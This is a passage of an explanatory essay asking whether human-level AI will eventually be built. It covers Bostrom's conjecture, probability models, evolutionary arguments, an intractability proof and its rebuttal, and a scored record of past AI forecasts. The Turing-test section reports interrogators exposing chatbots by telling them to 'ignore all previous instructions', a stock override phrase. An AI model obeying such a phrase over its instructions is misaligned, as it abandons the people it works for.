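Bostrom calls this a bold version of a milder idea, that people will eventually obtain most of the important capabilities. He names two ways the bold version could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with endless effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science continues. Someone could also accept the conjecture but expect science to stop.

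Short summaries of the conjecture tend to drop some of its qualifications. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, for example, leaves out the words "important basic" and so extends the conjecture to all technological capabilities that physics allows. Human-level AI is surely important, so the missing words matter little here. They matter more for testing the conjecture, because with them a defender can dismiss any capability that people never obtain as unimportant.

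### What "eventually" assumes

If something has some chance of happening each year, whether it must eventually happen depends on how that chance changes over time.

Take a constant yearly chance of success, p. The chance that every one of the first n years fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(success by year n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each year brings the same independent chance of building human-level AI, the probability that it has been built approaches 1 over time, however small that yearly chance is, as long as it is above zero. At 1% a year, success is 63% likely within a century and almost certain within a thousand years.

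Now suppose that the chance in year t, if nobody has succeeded before then, is 1/(t + 1)². It is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second and 1/16 in the third. It never reaches zero, so success is always possible. The chance of failing in year t is

1 − 1/(t + 1)² = t(t + 2)/(t + 1)²

Multiplying these for the first n years, nearly everything cancels:

(1×3)/(2×2) × (2×4)/(3×3) × … × n(n + 2)/(n + 1)² = (n + 2)/(2(n + 1))

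As n grows, this approaches 1/2. The total chance of success therefore never exceeds one half, even with unlimited time.

| Years of effort | Total chance at a constant 1% a year | Total chance at 1/(t + 1)² in year t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 49.95% |

A falling yearly chance doesn't always keep the total chance of success below 1. If the chance in year t is 1/(t + 1), it shrinks towards zero, but the total chance of success still approaches 1. When every yearly chance is below 1, success is certain in the long run only if the yearly chances add up to infinity.

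Bostrom's reasoning gives some reason to think the chance won't fall so fast, since general progress should make a neglected technology easier to build. But it could if researchers tried their best ideas first, or if each failure drove away funding and talent.

Work on human-level AI could also end permanently, through a catastrophe or a ban. Suppose that each year human-level AI arrives with probability p, work on it ends permanently with probability q, and otherwise the work continues. The chance that human-level AI ever arrives is then p/(p + q). If p is 1% and q is 0.2%, that chance is 83%. If the problem is ten times harder, so that p is 0.1%, the chance falls to 33%. Greater difficulty therefore makes human-level AI less likely ever to arrive, as well as delaying it, because there is more time for something to stop the work.

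### What evolution shows about difficulty

A common reason for thinking that the problem can't be too hard is that evolution solved it without foresight. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before humans managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out one version of the argument, which in simplified form runs:

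1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, producing it is not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The phrase "before long" makes the argument's conclusion a claim about timing. A weaker version that said "eventually" would still support the claim that human-level AI will be built at some point. Step 3 assumes that engineers are good enough at finding solutions, which needs evidence from outside biology. Most of the paper is about step 2.

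Because of an observation selection effect, our existence may tell us little about whether human-level intelligence evolves easily or only by extraordinary luck. Suppose it evolves on most planets with life in one universe, but on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in another. Every civilisation in either universe will find that it evolved on their own planet, because otherwise nobody would be there to look.

How much we can learn from it depends on an unsettled philosophical dispute. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up and learn that your room is one of the first ten.

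Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. That makes tails a hundred times more likely before you learn your room number, which exactly cancels the evidence from the room and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

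Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption strongly favours the universe where intelligence is common, because that universe contains vastly more people like us. Someone who accepts the assumption should keep believing this even if biological evidence favoured rare intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. Many people will find that too strong a conclusion to draw from the mere fact that we exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, with all evolved intelligent beings as the group we are sampled from, our existence favours neither universe, so the evidence has to come from the details of evolution on Earth.

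Intelligence evolved more than once, which the selection effect doesn't require, so the repetition is evidence about how much luck was needed. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches from ours. The path from the first simple nervous systems to clever animals therefore probably didn't require extraordinary luck. Luck could still have mattered earlier, since nervous systems evolved only once in the line that these animals share with us, or later, since no other living species has reached a human level.

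The timing of evolution is another clue to how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Suppose that intelligence requires n "hard steps" in a fixed order, each of which would typically take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the planets that complete them all within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is roughly (t/T)ⁿ. Humans appeared after about 80% of Earth's habitable period, with roughly a billion years left. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of successful planets would have finished so early. With 100 steps, the share would be about two in ten billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and the same model suggests at most one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the calculation limits only the number of steps, and a single step could still have been almost impossibly unlikely.

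Shulman and Bostrom conclude that these details partly answer the objection, and that evolution should still raise confidence that human-level AI is feasible. They are less hopeful about rerunning evolution on computers. They estimate that simulating the relevant nervous systems in a year could take between 10¹⁵ and 10²⁸ times the power of the fastest supercomputer of the time, unless engineers found much more efficient ways to search.

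Engineers can also study working brains and train machines on human writing, which evolution couldn't do. The selection effect doesn't apply to their results, because people would be here to observe AI research whether it succeeded or failed. A machine that proves a hard theorem is therefore evidence about how hard it is to produce intelligence, in a way that our own existence may not be.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

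Some critics accept that human-level AI is possible but argue that it is too hard to build. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and that a suitable program therefore exists. But they argue that nobody could find it by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Her data record without error what humans might do in each situation, and she can use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves at least slightly like a human. Her target is

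Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a random guess is in Bₛ. For example, if humans might do any of 5 things out of 1,000, a random guess succeeds 0.5% of the time. The program has to beat this by a margin ε(n), where n is the maximum length of the situation's description. The margin may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. She must also have a reasonable probability of finding such a program, but she doesn't have to find one every time.

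This is a low bar, but van Rooij and colleagues argue that reaching it is NP-hard. Computer scientists generally believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the case. For example, if the time doubled with each added unit of length, a problem of length 100 would need about 10³⁰ steps. A computer doing a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years.

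The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to a problem already considered hard. In that problem, someone receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a yes or no answer. They know that either a short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and they have to work out which. A fast learning method for Dr. Ingenia's task would solve this problem, because running it on the examples would show whether it could find a program that did better than chance. So if the problem really is hard, no such method exists. From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

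*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out a gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's data are supposed to describe human behaviour, but the examples in the hard problem can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those other patterns. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

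He replaces "human-like behaviour" in the proof with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, and every step still holds. The same reasoning would therefore imply that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would even imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable. That task is easy, so the argument must contain a mistake.

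Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. A person's chess moves nearly always obey the rules of chess, and written sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learning method can use this structure. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suits natural images, and some other design may suit human behaviour, though Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody may ever find it.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that it is specifically hard to learn. One possible argument is that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including some that nobody could work out from the results. But people have small working memories and usually write down the steps of a long calculation, and data that include those steps may be much easier to learn from. People may also use only a limited range of algorithms.

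Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible, and he agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. His reply doesn't establish how hard human-level AI would be to build. Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply only to learning from examples of behaviour, so it wouldn't rule out other routes to human-level AI, such as brain emulation.

### The record of past technology

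Techno-optimists often argue that people who doubt human-level AI are probably wrong, because people once said that heavier-than-air flight was impossible and they were wrong too.

This reasoning suffers from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. The story about flight is famous because aeroplanes flew. Experts also dismissed perpetual motion machines, but nobody retells that story, because the experts were right. Suppose that experts dismissed 100 inventions and five later worked. Someone who had heard only about those five would think that experts are always wrong, when they were right 95% of the time.

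*How to Think about Progress* (Agar, Whatley and Weijers, 2024) describes a related error called the horizon bias, the tendency to believe that whatever we can imagine technology doing is nearly within reach. The book attributes this bias to selective memory. People remember the Moon landing and the end of smallpox but forget the promises that came to nothing, partly because schools teach a sequence of inventions that worked. In the early 1970s, for example, cancer researchers had such faith in new chemotherapies that they expected to defeat the disease within five years.

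The cancer example is evidence against predicting dates confidently. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that human-level AI will eventually be built, because somebody may still cure cancer. Agar and colleagues also rely on anecdotes, which show that people forget failures but not how common failures are.

Testing the claim that feasible technologies eventually get built would require a base rate. A researcher would need a list of technologies that people considered feasible at some past date, written before anyone knew which would work, and would then have to check what became of each. Lists assembled afterwards mostly contain successes and notorious flops. Suppose a good list from 1900 had 100 entries and 60 of them exist today. The base rate for success within 126 years would be 60%. A defender of the claim could still insist that the other 40 will arrive eventually, and no finite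 record could prove otherwise. Base rates can therefore only test claims with a time limit, such as what people will build within a century.

Without such a list, individual cases can still show that some feasible technologies arrive very late. Charles Babbage designed his second Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator, in the 1840s. London's Science Museum built its calculating section in 1991, to a precision that engineers of Babbage's day could have achieved, and it worked. By then, electronic computers had long provided the same capability, much as one would expect from Bostrom's conjecture.

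Some technologies are abandoned, either after years of use or before they are finished. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. The United States spent about fifteen years trying to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft before cancelling the project in 1961. Neither is a clear counterexample to the conjecture, because people did obtain supersonic passenger flight, and missiles and mid-air refuelling met much of the military need for a nuclear-powered bomber.

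Human cloning is a better candidate. Scientists have cloned sheep and monkeys, so cloning a person is probably feasible. Many countries forbid it, and no case has been confirmed. But the first sheep cloned from an adult cell was born in 1996, which is too recent to show that no one will eventually clone a person, and few people want a clone badly enough to pay for one. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui has already broken a related taboo. In 2018 he announced the birth of gene-edited twins, despite a broad scientific consensus against creating such babies, and he later went to prison.

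Many people would like to restrict both human-level AI and cloning, but the commercial reward for building human-level AI is far larger. A ban on it would therefore have to be much stronger than the ban on cloning.

### Slowing AI down on purpose

People can decide to put less effort into building human-level AI, although both versions of the completion claim can make it sound as if that effort will continue unless disaster strikes. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI.

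Slowing AI development delays human-level AI but does not necessarily prevent it. Suppose the yearly chance of human-level AI is 2% and an agreement halves it to 1%. The time until the cumulative chance passes 50% rises from about 34 years to about 69, but human-level AI still arrives eventually if the effort continues and the yearly chance stays at 1%. A ten-year pause would similarly delay every date by about ten years. To refute the claim that human-level AI will eventually be built, restrictions would have to halt development indefinitely, or keep tightening so fast that the yearly chances add up to a finite total.

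If the world banned AI research forever while other science continued, the usual completion claim would not be refuted, because it applies only if people keep working on AI. Bostrom's conjecture would be false if the ban held, because it assumes only that scientific and technological efforts in general continue. His reasoning suggests that the ban would become harder to enforce, because ever smaller groups could break it as computers became cheaper and scientists learned more about intelligence. But better technology could also help governments detect violations. Which effect would be stronger depends on politics and policing, so it cannot be determined from physics.

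### From "possible" to "will be created"

One survey asked people separately whether "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, are possible and whether anyone will create them. Its figures are therefore about conscious machines, not human-level ability.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, questioned 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. The median answers were:

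| Question about digital minds | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Possible in principle | 90% |
| Created at some point | 73% |
| Created by 2100 | 65% |
| Created by 2050 | 50% |
| Created by 2040 | 40% |

The averages for the top two rows were 86.4% and 70.7%. Dividing the second by the first implies that respondents gave digital minds, if possible, about a four in five chance of ever existing. Some of their reasons for doubt were that digital minds may be very difficult to create, a catastrophe may come first, regulation may get in the way, and people may decide against creating them on ethical grounds.

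Those doubts apply less clearly to human-level AI. Companies can sell a machine's work whether or not it is conscious, so they have more reason to make it capable than to make it conscious. Someone who wants to avoid creating a being that can suffer might also accept a capable machine that feels nothing. Both points suggest that human-level AI, if it is possible, is more likely to be built than conscious AI, though fear of what very capable machines might do could reduce that likelihood.

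The survey's estimates also imply that the yearly chance of creating digital minds, if none exist yet, falls over time. Going from 40% by 2040 to 50% by 2050 implies a chance of about 1.8% a year, which drops to about 0.7% between 2050 and 2100. If it stayed at 0.7% forever, the total would approach 100%, but the median for "at some point" is only 73%. Medians from separate questions needn't fit together exactly. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important, but even this group did not treat their eventual creation as guaranteed.

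## How did earlier dated predictions of human-level AI turn out?

The completion claim gives no date, but several founders of AI research predicted when human-level AI would arrive, and most of their dates have passed. They rarely stated a probability, so most of their predictions can't be scored with the squared-error rule, but it is still possible to check whether the predicted event happened in time and how they arrived at the date.

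### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950) described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play it so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Playing the game that well for five minutes requires much less than human-level AI. Turing also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he gave no date for that.

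The storage figure came from estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favoured the low end and thought most of it held visual impressions, so he would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹. Engineers could already build stores of 10⁷, and the parts of their machines worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. That left the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that pace

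60 programmers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

So sixty people could do the job in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. This shows that fifty years might be enough, but not that anyone would spend them this way. Turing wanted a faster method and suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and that the real test would be to run the experiment at the end of the century.

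No machine could pass the Turing test in 2000. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) tried a simpler version in which each interrogator talked to only one partner. Interrogators judged GPT-4, with its best instructions, to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used Turing's own arrangement. Interrogators chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

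Some of the language models had little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had a persona to adopt, that of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-following chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. The machines passed for the human in these shares of games:

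| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% |

In a later experiment with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 with the persona passed for the human in 59% of games. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late.

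Turing's 30% standard was low enough that ELIZA nearly reached it with the online participants. Jones and Bergen used a stricter standard, that interrogators should do no better than chance, and the models with personas met that too.

Passing the test still doesn't show human-level intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models won because they made mistakes as a human would. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, so people who practised this might identify the machine more often.

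Turing's proposed method has held up better than his numbers. Developers train language models instead of writing them line by line, much as he hoped. But LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, or 6,500 times his storage estimate. A smaller model might also pass, so the game may need less storage.

### Simon's predictions

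In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon and Newell's reasons for optimism. Programs could already design small electric motors and play "a pretty fair game of checkers", and research was moving fast. But they had no measure of how fast the field was moving or how far it had to go.

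By 1967 no computer was close to the chess title, and none had proved an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996. The prediction about music is harder to score because critics disagree.

Even if the chess prediction had come true on time, it would not have brought human-level AI. In a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts of many early predictions. He quotes a 1983 history reporting that early AI researchers expected chess to reveal the core of human thought. Deep Blue later showed that a machine could play chess better than anyone in the world while being useless at nearly everything else.

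Simon's most quoted prediction is that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People often date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but it comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. The essay described the economy of 1985, according to Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Machines could not do all human work by 1980, twenty years after the essay, or by 1985.

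Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep an advantage in many jobs. But Simon meant comparative advantage, which depends on what each worker gives up by doing one job instead of another. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or make 2 repairs, while a person can process 10 invoices or make 1 repair. The machine is better at both. But the machine gives up 50 invoices for each repair and the person gives up only 10, so it makes sense for the person to do repairs. So Simon could expect people to keep working and still mean literally that machines would be able to do everything.

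Langlois finds that the essay's predictions about the division of labour "hold up remarkably well". Simon expected people to keep the jobs that need flexible movement, face-to-face service or unscripted problem solving. He correctly predicted which jobs would be hard to automate, but misjudged how soon machines would be able to do them.

### Minsky's predictions

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within the lifetime of people then alive. The word "may" makes this prediction almost impossible to score. In 1967 he wrote more definitely that "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" within a generation, with few areas of intellect left outside the reach of machines. His evidence was that machines could already learn games, handle abstract problems and deal with some ordinary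 language.

If a generation is thirty years at most, the deadline was 1997. "Substantially solved" is vague, but no reasonable reading fits the AI of 1997, which couldn't hold an ordinary conversation.

Minsky probably did not make the most extreme prediction attributed to him. In an article for *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", but Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggested that a Stanford robot could explore the Moon for months at a time, although the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

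### Vinge's prediction

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, predicted that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence. He added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Fisher and Severini (*Making AI Inevitable*, 2025) find three mechanisms in his argument: technological progress would keep accelerating, intelligent machines would design still better ones, and competition would push people to build them first. These are reasons to expect superhuman AI at some point, but none of them implies a date of 2023, which he based mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

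On an ordinary reading, the thirty-year prediction failed, because by 2023 nobody had built a superhuman intelligence or knew how to. A defender could reply that the chips and training methods that existed by then were the "means", and that nobody had yet used them well enough. The range of 2005 to 2030 is easier to judge, but it hasn't ended yet.

### How common the overconfidence was

These predictions are famous partly because they were bold. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications contain no prediction of when human-level AI would come, and he suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was one doubter. In 1961 he said that a computer could in principle imitate the brain exactly, but only if someone could describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could. He came close to accepting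 the possibility claim while rejecting an early date. At the same event, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked "Will I live so long?" in response to Minsky's optimism.

The first known survey of experts, from 1972, had 67 respondents, all British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Fifty years later, at the end of 2022, no system could do all the intellectual work of an adult. More than half of the respondents were therefore too optimistic, but only about a quarter were as optimistic as Simon.

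Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973. After that, most researchers had learned to avoid predicting it. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow job. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn that inflated expectations could end badly. The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992. Two are by Hans Moravec, and all three extrapolate computing power. The complaint that AI researchers have always promised human-level AI in twenty years is therefore wrong about most of the 1970s and 1980s.

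Some individuals did keep predicting advanced AI about 20 years ahead. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, so his central date was then 24 years away.

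In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed a database of 257 published predictions about AI going back to 1950. Ninety-five gave a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these to a single date. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, suggesting that expertise helped little.

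AI Impacts later found that the result about experts came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how people reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. AI Impacts also found that people working specifically on AGI expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. This could be because they know more about it, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

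The cluster at 15 to 25 years may also be weaker evidence about human judgment than it seems. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Forecasts collected from other groups might have had quite different dates.

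A forecaster who believed that human-level AI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year could consistently predict, in both 1960 and 1990, even odds of it arriving within about 20 years. But decades without success should make the forecaster doubt that the yearly chance was ever that high.

### The sceptics' record

Sceptics also made testable claims. Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* compared AI research to the attempt to turn base metals into gold. Dreyfus said that no computer could yet play a decent game of chess, and pointed out that a ten-year-old had beaten the leading program. In 1967 the program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself. He protested that he had never said computers would never play chess. His defence was fair, because his claim was about the programs of 1965 and was correct about them.

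Dreyfus also expected Simon's ten-year predictions to fail, and they did. Muehlhauser read the report expecting poor arguments but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". The report's broader claims are harder to score because Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer running the symbolic programs of the time. Today's language models are counterexamples to such claims only if the claims are read as covering all digital computers.

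Deutsch's 2012 remark that nobody could program an AGI any better than Turing could have in 1950 describes the state of knowledge in 2012 and is not a prediction. It can't be scored without agreement on what counts as a step towards AGI. In the same year, a neural network won the ImageNet photo-labelling competition by a wide margin, and today's leading AI systems grew out of that line of work. Someone who thinks these systems are partway to AGI will say Deutsch missed the important development as it happened. Deutsch could answer that labelling photographs has nothing to do with creating explanations.

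In 2018 the law professor Ryan Calo wrote that AI was "somewhere between a century and infinity away" from approximating all aspects of human cognition, and cited an "overwhelming scientific consensus". There was no such consensus. In the survey of machine-learning researchers published a year earlier, the combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. The economist David Friedman, replying in the online magazine Cato Unbound, agreed that human-level AI was unlikely within a decade or two but thought nobody could be confident about a whole century. He gave an example of experts being too pessimistic. Before the program AlphaGo became the world's strongest Go player, they had expected a program to need at least five to ten more years to beat a human champion.

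Human-level AI at any time before 2118 would refute Calo's claim, but even its lower limit can't be confirmed until then, and the "infinity" end can't be tested at all. Simon's twenty-year claim, by contrast, could have been confirmed at any time before its deadline but refuted only once the deadline passed. Counting failed predictions today therefore favours the sceptics, because many optimistic deadlines have passed while a deadline like Calo's is still almost a century away.

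### How much the missed dates matter

Simon and Minsky saw programs do a few impressive things and expected human-level AI to follow within a few decades. Critics later called this the first-step fallacy. Simon and Minsky's missed deadlines are good evidence against setting dates this way, and the same reasoning about today's systems will probably lead to similar errors.

The missed dates also count against confidence in an early arrival, though they have much less bearing on whether human-level AI is possible. Suppose that in 1960 someone was 95% sure that it was possible, and divided that 95% equally between a fast and a slow hypothesis, each with a constant yearly chance of success. By 2020, sixty years without human-level AI would have changed the probabilities like this:

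| Hypothesis | Probability in 1960 | Chance of no success by 2020 | Probability in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible, with even odds within 20 years | 47.5% | 12.5% | 12% |
| Possible, with even odds within 200 years | 47.5% | 81% | 78% |
| Impossible | 5% | 100% | 10% |

The last column shows each starting probability multiplied by the chance of no success, then rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The probability of the fast hypothesis falls from nearly one half to about one eighth. The probability that human-level AI is possible falls only from 95% to 90%, because sixty years of failure was also likely under the slow hypothesis. These numbers are only an illustration and leave out everything else people learned in those sixty years, including what AI systems had become able to do.

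A more confident prediction would have scored worse. Someone who was 95% sure in 1960 that human-level AI would arrive by 1980 gave only a 5% chance to what actually happened.

We can learn little about a forecast from missed dates that were predicted with a different method. Simon started from a handful of impressive programs, whereas Moravec and Vinge extrapolated decades of measurements of computer hardware. We can test their dates by checking whether those hardware trends continued and whether enough computing power would produce human-level AI.

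## Can computing power and estimates of the brain give a date?

A trend in computing power gives a date for human-level AI only if someone also estimates how much computing power is enough. Forecasters usually base that estimate on the brain, because it already produces human-level intelligence. They estimate how many operations a second a brain performs, then extend the trend to find the year when computers would match it.

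### Matching the brain's hardware

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program takes about 100 instructions per detection, so to match the retina a computer needs

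1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴. His estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's figure as a lower estimate. For an upper one he counted the signals between neurons:

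10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 connections each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits a signal ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer managed 1.5 × 10¹². Supercomputers needed about six doublings to reach 10¹⁴ and sixteen to reach 10¹⁷. Bostrom gave these dates, some of which are a year or two later than the bare arithmetic:

| Estimate of the brain | Speed doubles every 12 months | Speed doubles every 18 months |
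|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations a second | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ operations a second | 2015 | 2024 |

Much of the method's appeal is that even large errors in estimating the brain's computing power barely change the predicted date. A thousandfold disagreement shifts it by only ten doublings of computing power, or ten to fifteen years.

Computers reached the predicted speeds on time. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, and IBM's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, but neither led to human-level AI. Bostrom had never thought that hardware would be enough. Neuroscientists would also have to work out how the brain learns, which he thought might take fifteen years, though he called this "a wild guess". In a 2008 postscript he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

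Moravec expected a further delay because nobody would use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He therefore predicted when a $1,000 computer would reach 10¹⁴ operations a second, and his date was the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, does about 8 × 10¹³ standard arithmetic operations a second, so this prediction was roughly right.

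Moravec's earlier dates were worse. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he thought computers were a million times too weak for human-level AI and the gap could close in ten years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his estimate of the brain's computing power rose from 10¹² in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The last increase came from scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by volume instead of by number of neurons. This increase hardly changed his date, because computing had also become cheaper faster than he expected.

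### Exponentials and S-curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. The RTX 4090 is more than 200 times slower than that, although counting less precise arithmetic narrows the gap.

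Kurzweil's confidence in the trend comes from his law of accelerating returns. As Fisher and Severini explain it, he accepts that each technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off, tracing an S-curve. But he holds that a new technology then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and that this "cascade of S-curves" adds up to continued exponential growth. He extends the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s.

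The record of computer prices supports part of this. Applying the law to all technology, or to intelligence, is much more speculative because there is no agreed way to measure either. The historian Henry Adams tried something similar before Kurzweil. In 1909, he used the growth of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

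Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with S-curves, objects that nothing grows exponentially forever. He thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. The mistake is easy to make. Take one quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, and others that start the same way but have a ceiling K:

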